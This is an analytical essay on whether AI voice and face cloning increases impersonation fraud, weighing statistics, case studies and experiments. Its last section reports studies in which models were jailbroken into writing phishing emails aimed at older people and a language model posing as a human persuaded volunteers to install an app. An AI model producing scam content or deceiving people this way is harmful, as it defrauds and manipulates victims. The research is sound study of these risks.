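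CEO fraud losses halved in 2025 to their lowest level since 2020, and cases fell to 197, the lowest number in the series. The other forms of impersonation fraud also fell, while investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams all reached records. A convincing copy of a known voice should help most with impersonation fraud, yet this type of fraud was shrinking during the years when such copies became cheap and good.

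UK Finance credits the fall in losses to warnings to customers and "confirmation of payee", a check that the name on the receiving account matches the one the payer typed. This check works however convincing the caller is, so voice clones may have improved impostors' chances of persuading an employee without improving their chances of getting paid. While those losses fell, attempted scams of all kinds rose 62% in 2025 at nine British institutions, according to data that BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, contributed to the UK Finance report.

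The share of authorised fraud losses that began by telephone or text message also fell, from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. The size of this decline is uncertain because the share of losses whose origin the banks could not establish rose from 4% to 24% over the same period, and some of those may have begun with a call.

### A few cases can change the total

The 2025 total for British CEO fraud was so small that one theft of £6 million would have doubled it. In fraud generally, a few very large losses account for much of the money, which limits what a yearly total can show about a rare kind of crime. Among Americans aged 60 and over who reported impostor scams and other frauds in 2024, individual losses of $100,000 or more made up 68% of the $2.4 billion lost, according to Quartz (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an FTC official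 who attributed part of the 2025 increase to a sharp rise in the number of such losses.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain how to tell how concentrated losses are. When a few people lose far more than everyone else, the mean is much higher than the median, the loss of the person in the middle. In older IC3 data the mean was $5,580 and the median $575, a ratio of 9.7. The two Microsoft researchers use a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, in which the top fraction P of victims accounts for a share W of all losses:

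W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The number α describes the shape of the tail, and losses become more concentrated as it approaches 2. Household wealth in the United States has an α of about 2.32, and the richest 1% own about a third of it. For losses, a ratio of 9.7 implies an α of about 2.05, which means the top 1% of victims bear 78% of the total.

AI's share of BEC losses depends on so few cases that one more could change it substantially. If another company had lost $25 million to a cloned executive in 2025 and said so in its complaint, AI-related BEC losses would have risen from $30 million to $55 million, and their share of BEC losses from 1.0% to 1.8%. If a company lost that much the same way but did not mention AI, the AI-related total would omit a loss nearly as large as the $30 million it recorded. One year's figure is therefore a poor guide to the next, even if every complaint is accurate.

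### How surveys inflate losses

IC3 adds up complaints and does not scale them to the population, so its total leaves out everyone who never complains. Surveys are meant to fill that gap, but Florêncio and Herley argue that surveys of cybercrime are too unreliable for the purpose. A survey multiplies each answer by the size of the population divided by the number of people who responded. With 1,000 respondents standing for 200 million adults, every reported dollar counts 200,000 times:

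$50,000 × (200,000,000 / 1,000) = $10 billion

One person who reports a $50,000 loss therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate, whether the loss was real, exaggerated or entered by mistake. These errors do not cancel out, because people can overstate a loss by any amount but cannot report one below zero. The FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft excluded two answers, one because it was inconsistent with the record and the other because it did not describe identity theft. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the estimate.

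Survey estimates are even less reliable for rare crimes. If 2% of people have suffered a certain crime, a survey of 1,000 finds about 20 victims, and if losses are as concentrated as American wealth, one of those victims will account for about half of the estimated losses. If victims are five times as likely as others to answer the survey, the estimated number of victims will be about five times too high. When a crime affects 1% of people and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported cases may be invented. The FTC's survey estimates of identity theft losses fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. Florêncio and Herley regard this as either a remarkable dip or noise.

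Voice-cloning fraud is rarer than identity theft, and its losses are probably at least as concentrated among a few victims. A survey measuring it would need an enormous sample and would depend on victims knowing whether the voice they heard was cloned.

### Estimates and forecasts of AI fraud

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans really lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate starts from the FBI's data and allows for crimes that nobody reported. Dividing it by the FBI's figures gives the size of the allowance:

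- all losses: $148.2 billion / $20.877 billion = 7.1
- cryptocurrency: $80.7 billion / $11.367 billion = 7.1
- AI: $6.3 billion / $0.893 billion = 7.1

The $6.3 billion estimate for AI fraud is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by about seven, the same factor used for all other losses. This assumes that victims of AI fraud report it as often as other victims report theirs, and it also multiplies any losses linked to AI by mistake. Although beSpacific describes the $6.3 billion as "another" sum, it should already be part of the $148.2 billion, because the FBI applies its AI label to existing types of crime rather than treating AI fraud as a separate type.

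Forecasting losses to deepfakes, meaning artificial audio or video of real people, requires a starting figure and a growth rate. The FBI first published its AI category for 2025, so there is only one year of official American data and no growth rate. A forecaster might borrow the 26% growth in all reported losses in 2025. Two years at that rate would turn the federation's $6.3 billion into $10 billion by 2027, the FBI's $893 million into $1.4 billion, and the $42 million closest to live impersonation into $67 million. The largest forecast is about 150 times the smallest, entirely because of what the forecaster chose to count as AI fraud in 2025.

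## What did cloned voices and faces contribute in the largest known frauds?

The FBI's totals can't show whether a theft depended on AI. Individual cases help a little, because the order of events shows what the victim already believed before hearing a cloned voice. As far as published accounts show, AI was used only for imitation in the cases below, and people did the rest with ordinary tools, from choosing the target to moving the money.

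### Fideuram

In February 2026, thieves got the Italian bank Fideuram to send about €95 million abroad. The story came out in September, when the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* published a reconstruction. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) and il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) both retell that reconstruction, so they don't independently confirm it.

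The thieves targeted Paolo Molesini, then the bank's chairman, who could tell its finance director to pay. They first sent him a WhatsApp message posing as Carlo Messina, chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. Their cover story was that Intesa wanted to make an urgent deal abroad but couldn't pay directly because of technical problems.

Molesini then took a telephone call from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy, whom he knew personally. According to the reconstruction, the thieves had cloned Nastasi's voice with AI. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and the finance director sent the money on Molesini's instructions, mostly to China and Hong Kong. Nastasi's was the only cloned voice, and the false chief executive communicated only in writing. Neither Italian account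 mentions a video call, so versions of the story with cloned executives on screen don't match these accounts.

Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm after the money had left. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, il Giornale reports, and Milan prosecutors traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal. At least €36 million is still missing, and the thieves have converted it into cryptocurrency. These sums add up to about €89 million, leaving about €6 million of the rounded total unexplained. The prosecutors have had at least one suspect's name for months, but it may be fictitious, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026).

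The cloned voice may well have been decisive. A call from a lawyer Molesini knew would have seemed to confirm the WhatsApp message independently, which a stranger's voice could not have done. But the impostor could have posed as a lawyer Molesini had never met, told the same story and sent the same emails. Neither account covers how long the call lasted, what Molesini asked, or whether he had already decided to pay.

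The evidence for cloning is also weak. Neither Il Post nor il Giornale mentions a recording of the call or any seized software. A human mimic could have made the call, although cloning a business lawyer's voice from recorded talks would be far easier than finding someone who could imitate it. If the thieves did clone the voice and the call was a real conversation, they probably used voice conversion, since typing each reply would have left long silences.

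The size of the theft depended more on the choice of target than on the cloned voice. Fideuram manages about €450 billion, and according to Il Post a request for nearly €100 million was normal for a deal of this kind. The thieves could not have used the same clone to take that much from a company that never makes such payments.

### The New York indictment

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment that accuses Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking part in the theft of about $129 million from companies around the world. Police in Spain and Britain had arrested the men between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition. No court has yet tested the allegations.

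The group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, often through their accounting departments (Associated Press, in ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). An employee would get an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. Sometimes the first message came through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign (Edelson, *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, 2026). The group then called by phone or video, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive sent the employee to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and gave the payment instructions.

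A clone is more useful for imitating the chief executive than the lawyer, because an employee may know the boss's voice but has probably never spoken to the lawyer. The group used AI to look and sound like the lawyers as well, according to *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026). But prosecutors also describe a much simpler tool, a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" that belonged to Soall, who allegedly played most of the British lawyers. The script was meant to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues, according to *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026). The thieves relied on a person with a script for this, even though a colleague could have exposed the fraud by walking into the real chief executive's office.

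One failed attempt suggests that fraudsters did not always need the chief executive's voice. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a payment of $2.85 million. Other staff had to process the payment, and the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. Edelson describes a written message in the chief executive's name and a fake lawyer, but no call from a cloned chief executive. If there was no such call, the message and the fake lawyer were enough to persuade the employee.

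The prosecutors' list of victims allows a rough estimate of how often the scheme worked. WCBM's *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (2026) gives the losses of individual companies, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. Six companies lost about $31.9 million between them, or $5.3 million each on average. If the other thefts were of similar size, about 24 companies paid:

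$129 million / $5.3 million ≈ 24

With at least 2,000 companies targeted, that would be a success rate of about 1% or less. The true rate could be higher if prosecutors listed only the largest thefts and left out companies that paid smaller sums. The estimate is also a poor measure of how persuasive the voices were, because many of the companies may have ignored the first email.

The case also casts doubt on the FBI's figure of $30 million for BEC losses in 2025 complaints that mention AI. Five of the six listed companies are American, and those five lost about $20.4 million. The published accounts don't date these thefts, but if most happened in 2025, either this group caused much of the $30 million in losses or some of its victims didn't mention AI in their complaints.

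The scheme also needed someone to launder the money, which passed through accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China before the group turned it into cryptocurrency. Hazan allegedly handled much of this and, according to Edelson, boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. Greig gives the same sum as the total since 1994. The three-year figure is about three times what this scheme took, so if it is true, Hazan must have had other sources of stolen money. In that case, the laundering did not depend on voice cloning, and the group could use an existing laundering business.

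### Why prosecutors called it "super intelligence"

The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) accuses the men of using "super intelligence ('SI')". Most news reports use "AI" instead. A reader who takes "super intelligence" in its usual sense could think the men had something far more capable than a voice cloner.

The wording reflects a government naming rule. On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the announcement, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name*).

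Under that rule, prosecutors would use the same label for a $5 voice-cloning subscription and the most capable model in the world. The alleged fraud also began in 2024, well before the order. The label therefore doesn't show what the tools could do. Neither ABC News nor Greig names the software or describes how well it worked on a call.

### The Hong Kong video meeting

In the best-known deepfake fraud, thieves took HK$200 million (about $25 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. Police announced the theft in February 2024 without naming the company. Posing as the chief financial officer in Britain, the thieves wrote to a finance employee and invited the employee to a video conference about confidential transactions. The other people at the meeting looked and sounded like colleagues, but all were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers to five local bank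 accounts.

Police Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said the videos of these people were made in advance rather than live and involved no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *multinational loses hk200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). RTHK (2024) quotes Chan as believing that the fraudster had downloaded videos and used AI to add false voices. Hong Kong's security chief later gave the same account, The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports.

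Chan's "I believe" suggests an inference, but the victim's memory of the meeting supports it. The false finance chief spent most of the time giving instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. The main meeting is not an example of real-time impersonation, but the thieves also contacted staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video call, and it is unclear whether those calls were recordings too.

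The thieves avoided the hardest technical problem, answering in real time, by staging a meeting in which the victim only had to listen. Their cover story made a recording good enough, because a junior employee may not expect to interrupt a senior executive who is giving orders about a secret deal. The thieves also left before the victim would naturally have asked questions.

The faces seem to have mattered. According to Il Post, the employee was suspicious of the first message and was then invited to the meeting. The employee paid after the meeting, which is the clearest sign in any of these cases that an imitation changed a victim's mind. Human impostors could hardly have done the same, since the thieves would have needed convincing lookalikes for several colleagues at once. The software was therefore superhuman in a useful way, although the thieves could prepare and edit its output without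 time pressure.

The employee made the transfers over about a week, so the deception also had to last for days. China Daily (2024) reports that the fraud was discovered when the employee contacted headquarters. An earlier call to the real finance chief could have saved at least some of the money, however convincing the video was.

### The false minister and the Ferrari call

In 2025, someone posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked Massimo Moratti, the former president of the football club Inter Milan, for €1 million. The impostor said the money would free two hostages in the Middle East, but the hostages did not exist. Moratti paid, and prosecutors later recovered nearly all of the money, according to il Giornale.

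It is doubtful that this case was an AI fraud. According to il Giornale, the Fideuram theft differed from earlier deceptions, including this one, because it used a cloned voice. Crosetto's voice would have been familiar from television, so a clone could have helped. But a story that combined a minister's authority, a secret and lives at risk might have persuaded Moratti without one, and impostors had used similar stories before voice cloning existed.

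The attempted fraud against the carmaker Ferrari, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, is better evidence about live imitation. An executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. In the call that followed, the voice resembled Vigna's, including his southern Italian accent. The executive grew suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

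The caller failed because they didn't know the title, which no recording of Vigna's voice would contain. A language model could have produced a fluent reply but would have had to guess the title. The attempt shows that even a convincing live voice may not be enough for a fraud to succeed. But the question worked only because the executive thought to ask it, and Molesini apparently asked nothing that exposed the person impersonating Nastasi.

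### How far the cases can show what the imitation did

In the Fideuram, New York, Hong Kong and Ferrari cases, the request first arrived in writing. The voice or face came later, to confirm what the target had already read. Its contribution is hard to isolate, because a victim who pays after a message, a call and an email may not know which one convinced them.

The question can be put in terms of success rates. Suppose that thieves succeed in a share p₁ of attempts with a clone and would succeed in a share p₀ without it, and that they steal the same amount each time. The share of the stolen money that depends on the clone is then

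c = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The FBI's data don't include this factor. If the New York group succeeded with 1.2% of its targets and would have succeeded with 0.6% using ordinary voices, c is 50%, and the clones account for about $65 million of the $129 million. If ordinary voices would have worked on 1.1%, c is only about 8%, and the clones account for about $11 million. The indictment supports a very rough guess at p₁, but p₀ can't be worked out from it.

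The known cases are also a skewed sample. Large thefts reach the courts and newspapers, while most failed attempts stay private unless a company chooses to talk about them, as in the Ferrari case. People who describe the thefts may have reasons to emphasise the technology. A victim fooled by a perfect clone looks less careless than one who obeyed a WhatsApp message, and police may want to warn the public about a new danger.

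The imitation was most probably decisive in Hong Kong, where the victim had been suspicious, but the main meeting there was prerecorded. At Fideuram, a cloned voice was plausibly decisive and probably live, although the accounts leave both points open. In the New York scheme, imitation may have been decisive for some companies and unnecessary for others. So none of the successful thefts firmly proves that real-time impersonation made a very large loss possible. The table compares the cases, with the New York column based on the prosecutors' allegations.

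| Step | Fideuram, 2026 | New York indictment, 2024–2026 | Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | False minister, 2025 | Ferrari, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chairman of the bank | Staff able to make payments, at thousands of companies | Finance employee | Wealthy businessman | Senior executive |
| Cover story | Urgent deal abroad for the parent company | Confidential deal | Confidential transactions | Ransom for two hostages | Confidential acquisition |
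| First contact | WhatsApp message from false chief executive | Email or e-signature message from false chief executive | Email from false finance chief | Not clear | WhatsApp messages from false chief executive |
| Imitation | Cloned voice of a lawyer the target knew | AI voices and some faces; human with a script as lawyer | Recorded AI video of several colleagues | Minister's voice, AI use doubtful | Live imitation of chief executive's voice |
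| Approval | Chairman instructed finance director | Deceived employees; one firm's operations staff refused | Deceived employee | Target himself | None: a personal question ended the call |
| Payment | About €95m, mostly to China and Hong Kong | About $129m, to accounts in several countries | About $25m, in 15 transfers | About €1m | None |
| Recovery | More than €40m returned and €13m seized; at least €36m missing | None reported | None reported | Nearly all | Not needed |
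| Likely role of the imitation | Plausibly decisive | Varied; often perhaps only added credibility | Probably decisive, but not live | Unknown | Convincing but insufficient |

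## How much have impostors stolen without cloned voices or faces?

The AI cases don't show how often the thieves would have succeeded against the same victims without a clone. Thefts by impostors who had no such software can't show that either, but they do show how much people can steal by impersonation alone. The oldest of these frauds happened before usable voice cloning existed. The others are recent, and nothing published about them establishes that the offenders cloned anyone's voice or face.

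### The fake chief executive and the fake minister

CEO fraud was well known long before AI could imitate a chief executive. The Algemeiner's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* calls Gilbert Chikli, a Franco-Israeli fraudster, the pioneer of the method. A French court convicted him in his absence in 2015 and sentenced him to seven years, but he went on living openly in Israel.

Israeli prosecutors charged four immigrants from France with using the same approach to take about $10 million from five European companies, according to The Algemeiner. A perfume retailer made the largest payment, almost $6.2 million, to a Bulgarian account after the impostors posed as an employee of its supplier Chanel. They relied on fake email accounts and forged documents. Fox News, covering what appears to be the same case, describes callers who claimed to be senior executives and ordered transfers. It says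 such scams cost companies $1.8 billion in two years. It gives no source for that figure, but even if it is several times too high, it is far more than the $30 million in BEC losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025.

Chikli's next fraud was closer to a live deepfake. In 2015 and 2016, he and Anthony Lasarevitsch ran a scheme in which impostors posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy people to pay for secret state operations. Courthouse News reports that on video calls, one impostor sat behind a fake official desk in a silicone mask of Le Drian's face. He was impersonating Le Drian in real time and could answer any question without delay.

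In March 2020, a Paris court found that the two men, who denied the charges, were the masterminds and that three victims had paid about €55 million. Chikli received 11 years in prison and a €2 million fine, and Lasarevitsch seven years and a €1 million fine, according to The News International. An appeal court upheld the convictions that September but cut Chikli's sentence to 10 years. Monaco Tribune's *Le Drian Case* (2020) reports that the charges also covered a plan to impersonate Prince Albert II of Monaco.

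The amounts for individual victims are less certain than the total. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors said that the Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of Ismaili Muslims, sent €20 million to Poland and China in five transfers. Banks froze three of these, and €7.7 million disappeared. Turkish businessman Inan Kirac allegedly sent more than $47 million, believing it was a ransom for two journalists held in Syria. That is about €40 million at the exchange rate the article uses elsewhere, so the two men would have sent about €60 million, more than the reported total for all three victims. The difference may come from exchange rates or from how the courts counted the frozen payments.

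The fraud also provides a success rate, which is rare for crimes of this kind. The false minister contacted more than 150 people by telephone or video and deceived three of them, or at most 2%. The group in the New York indictment, which allegedly used AI voices and faces, probably succeeded with about 1% of its targets or fewer. The mask fraud also took more for each person approached:

- false minister: €55 million / 150 ≈ €370,000
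- New York group: $129 million / 2,000 ≈ $65,000

Both results are upper limits, since each group may have approached more people. Chikli's group chose rich individuals and spoke to them, while many of the New York group's targets may only have received an email, so the comparison doesn't show that a mask is more convincing than a deepfake. But Chikli's fraud does show that two men with a mask, a desk and a good story could steal tens of millions of euros by imitating a face their victims could have seen on television.

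### Posing as someone the victim has never met

A thief who can't imitate a particular person can pose as a stranger instead. On August 18, 2024, a man claiming to work for Google called a cryptocurrency investor in Washington, D.C., and asked about attempts to break into his account. A second caller claimed to be from the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini and warned of malware. The callers got the investor to give them access to his Google Drive and reveal security codes, and the group stole more than 4,100 bitcoin, according to Kunzelman (2026), in *‘Oh, my God! Bro, bro, I’m going to spaz out!’*.

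The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional 12 Defendants Charged in RICO Conspiracy* values the stolen bitcoin at over $230 million at the time, while Kunzelman puts it at over $240 million. Either figure is more than five times the $42 million in 2025 losses that the FBI labeled as AI-related and that come closest to live impersonation. A cloned voice would not have helped, because the investor didn't know what the supposed employees sounded like.

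To choose whom to call, some members of the group stole or bought databases of cryptocurrency users, and others searched them for the most valuable targets, according to the indictment. The callers then told people that their accounts were under attack and offered to help. By early September 2026, ten of the 18 people charged had pleaded guilty, and the alleged ringleader, Malone Lam, was due to have a hearing on a plea agreement.

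Impostors can also call a company's help desk, whose staff reset passwords for employees they may never have met. The caller gives an employee's name and some personal details, claims to be locked out, and asks the staff to reset the password or register a new device for login codes. If they agree, the caller can log in as the employee and look for ways into more important systems.

The casino company MGM Resorts suffered an intrusion of this kind in September 2023. In the best-known account, which comes from people claiming to speak for the attackers, the attackers found an employee on LinkedIn and got in with a ten-minute call to the help desk. The attack disrupted slot machines, hotel bookings and room keys. MGM told investors in October 2023 that the attack would reduce its earnings by about $100 million, and that it had spent up to $10 million more on consultants and legal fees.

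A cyberattack in April 2025 forced the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) to stop taking online orders for more than six weeks. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers got in through a "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. According to press reports, they deceived a help desk. M&S estimated that the attack cost it about £300 million in operating profit, before insurance and other savings, and later received £100 million from its insurers.

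Neither company has said that the caller used a cloned voice. NCC Group's testers used live voice conversion and also persuaded staff to reset passwords, but these two intrusions suggest that an ordinary voice may have been enough. Most of the harm came from disruption, not from money paid to the impostor. The attackers got in with a plausible voice, and the damage then depended on what they could reach and how long the companies took to recover.

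### Was anyone imitated in the Binance theft?

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. That is about seven times the total losses in all the complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies involvement.

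The attack took almost five months. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with and promoted through a search advertisement. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

In September, they contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. The recruiter posed as a project director at a company that did not exist, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The first interview was with a fake human resources representative, who shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). The engineer also had a video call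 with the company's supposed chief executive. Near the end of the process, the interviewers assigned a coding exercise whose files installed malware on the engineer's work computer.

On October 20, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more employees' machines. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the system that authorises transfers. The first cryptocurrency left within four minutes, and transfers continued for almost four hours, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

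None of these accounts describes the attackers imitating a real person the engineer knew. The attackers invented the company, its chief executive and its human resources representative. The interviewers may have used AI to change their faces or voices, or taken the photos and videos from a real stranger's account, but either way they would not have been copying someone the engineer could recognise. The theft is therefore not real-time impersonation as defined here, whatever other AI the attackers used.

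The Binance hackers may well have used AI. Security experts suspect that it helped them research targets and deceive employees, but nobody has confirmed this (Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He lists a tampered tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says, "None of it required a model." Segal thinks the theft was new because the victim had AI, not because the attackers did.

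Segal did not blame a deepfake, although he had a commercial reason to, since his company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls. His argument shows that the attackers could have managed without AI of their own, but not that they did. Nothing published explains how much the internal AI tool helped them, or whether they could have reached the other two computers without it.

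The fake interview also gave the victim a reason to keep quiet, another advantage that no voice cloner provides. As Segal points out, an employee who becomes suspicious afterwards can't report the problem without admitting to having looked for another job on a work computer.

| Case | Who the impostors posed as | Could the target have recognised that person? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False minister, 2015–2016 | A real minister | Yes, from television | About €55m paid by three people |
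| MGM, 2023 | An employee, by the best-known account | Probably not | About $100m in lost earnings |
| Bitcoin theft, 2024 | Google and Gemini staff | No | Over $230m from one person |
| M&S, 2025 | Probably someone entitled to a password reset | Probably not | About £300m in lost profit, before insurance |
| Binance, 2026 | Staff of an invented company | No | About $6.3bn, with about $2.85bn frozen or intercepted |

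### Larger thefts or more thieves?

Impostors who didn't clone voices have already stolen at least as much as those in the largest known thefts that used cloned voices. In the bitcoin theft, one person lost about twice as much as thieves got Fideuram to send abroad. So the size of a theft alone is not evidence that AI made it possible.

These cases also suggest a stricter test of uplift, which is to compare the Fideuram theft with the best plan the thieves had without cloning software. Even if the same call would have failed in the wrong voice, they could have chosen a different plan. Four of the five plans in the table probably needed no recognisable voice or face.

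One weakness of this comparison is that people know about these cases because the losses were enormous. Apart from the mask fraud, the cases don't show how often such plans fail. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. A state-backed group can keep trying, but most criminals can't spend five months on one target.

AI could therefore matter more by increasing the number of people who can carry out such frauds. Yearly losses can be written as

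H = N × k × p × L

where N is the number of capable groups, k is the number of attempts each group makes in a year, p is the share that succeed and L is the average amount stolen. Suppose that ten skilled groups steal $50 million a year each, or $500 million in total. If cheap software allows 40 less skilled groups to steal $10 million each, yearly losses rise to $900 million, although no group steals more than the original ten did. That would be outsized harm in the sense of a large yearly total, without a larger record theft.

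One possible argument that AI matters more than the older cases suggest is that skilled impostors used to be rare and worked in few languages. Chikli's career gives this some support. He is credited with pioneering CEO fraud and was also a mastermind of the mask fraud a decade later. The four people charged in Israel came from France too. If good impostors had been common, the same small circle might not have kept appearing.

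The more recent cases, however, suggest that posing as support staff or a locked-out employee in one's own language doesn't require unusual talent. The four defendants whom the Justice Department lists as callers in the bitcoin case were 18 to 22 years old, and according to Kunzelman, Lam left school in the eighth grade. In July 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on M&S and two other retailers, though neither arrests nor charges prove guilt. Imitating a particular person probably does require unusual talent, so voice cloning could let many new offenders do it.

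The argument about languages is weaker for a voice cloner alone, because voice conversion doesn't translate. If AI has mainly spread fraud to new languages, language models are the more likely cause, so the spread would be poor evidence that a single narrow capability was responsible.

The size of the largest theft can't settle the matter, because more thieves would also tend to produce a larger record. Under the Pareto distribution, which describes losses concentrated among a few victims, the typical size of the largest of n thefts grows in proportion to

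n^(1/(α − 1))

If α is 2.05, the value implied by older FBI data, doubling the number of thefts would typically make the largest one about 1.9 times as large, even if AI had not improved anyone's methods.

Tracking how thefts of every size change would be more useful. If AI only adds offenders as capable as the existing ones, small, medium and large thefts should all increase by roughly the same proportion. If the new offenders are less skilled, small and medium thefts should increase most. But if AI lets existing offenders steal more each time, large thefts should make up a growing share of cases. To distinguish these possibilities, police and banks would have to record failed attempts as well as losses, and note whether the impostor imitated someone the target knew.

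Investigators could also link thefts to particular groups and count how many offenders are new. The alleged laundering business behind the New York scheme suggests that experienced criminals had adopted a new tool, but one case can't show whether that is typical.

Comparing countries would test the claim about languages. If a shortage of fluent impostors used to protect companies in Finland, Hungary or Japan, CEO fraud should now be growing faster there than in Britain or France. Britain had only 197 successful cases in 2025, which suggests that not many new offenders have appeared there. But if the language argument is right, Britain should have changed the least, because fraudsters who spoke English were never scarce.

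## What do experiments show that AI adds to a deception?

In experiments, researchers can try an AI-assisted deception on some people and a version without AI on others, a comparison that the criminal cases lack. They can then compare the success rate with AI, p₁, to the rate without it, p₀, to find c, the share of successes that depend on AI.

How much AI adds to a deception in an experiment depends on whom it replaces, since a careless spammer is easier to outdo than a skilled fraudster. It also depends on which ability differs between the groups being compared. Most experiments have tested how well a language model writes or converses, so they are weak evidence about what a cloned voice would add.

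### Phishing emails

A phishing email tries to get its recipient to click a link, open a file or reveal a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25 and counted how many in each group clicked the link they received.

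| Who produced the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Spammers (an existing spam email, lightly edited) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

c is (54 − 12) / 54, or 78%, compared with ordinary spam, and zero compared with the experts' email. A spammer who starts using AI might therefore gain a lot, while a skilled fraudster might not become any more persuasive. The zero is imprecise because each group had only 25 people, so the true difference between AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

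The AI searched the web for each person's work and interests and then wrote them an individual email, while the experts sent their whole group the same invitation to join a research project. About 40% of the survey answers from people who received AI emails named personal details as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the experts' group, but the AI emails got no more clicks. The clearest gain was in labour. The researchers took about 34 minutes to look up one person and write a comparable email by hand, and the AI did it for about four cents. AI could therefore affect yearly losses by raising the number of attempts an offender could afford, but it did not raise the share that succeed.

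*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, which works out to 4.5% of the 268 emails sent. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the experiment can't show what the AI added. One of the emails that worked offered free coffee at a charity event, and a person could have written it in a few minutes.

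The study is better evidence about whether people can get AI models to help with scams. Heiding and Lermen asked six leading models for scam messages aimed at older people, using four simple approaches such as claiming to be a researcher. Four of the models complied at least 70% of the time with one or more approaches. The other two, Claude and GPT-5, were the least likely to help.

The senders in the example emails from both experiments were invented people. Both experiments tested writing, and the 2024 experiment also tested web research. A language model has both abilities because it is broadly capable.

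### A week of conversation

In romance-baiting, a stranger slowly befriends the victim as part of a cryptocurrency scheme. Nearly all the contact is written, which suits a language model. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) mapped one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. The researchers then tested whether a model could do the trust-building.

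In one experiment, volunteers chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed that both partners were human, but one was a language model posing as a person. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners succeeded with 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the model than in the human partners.

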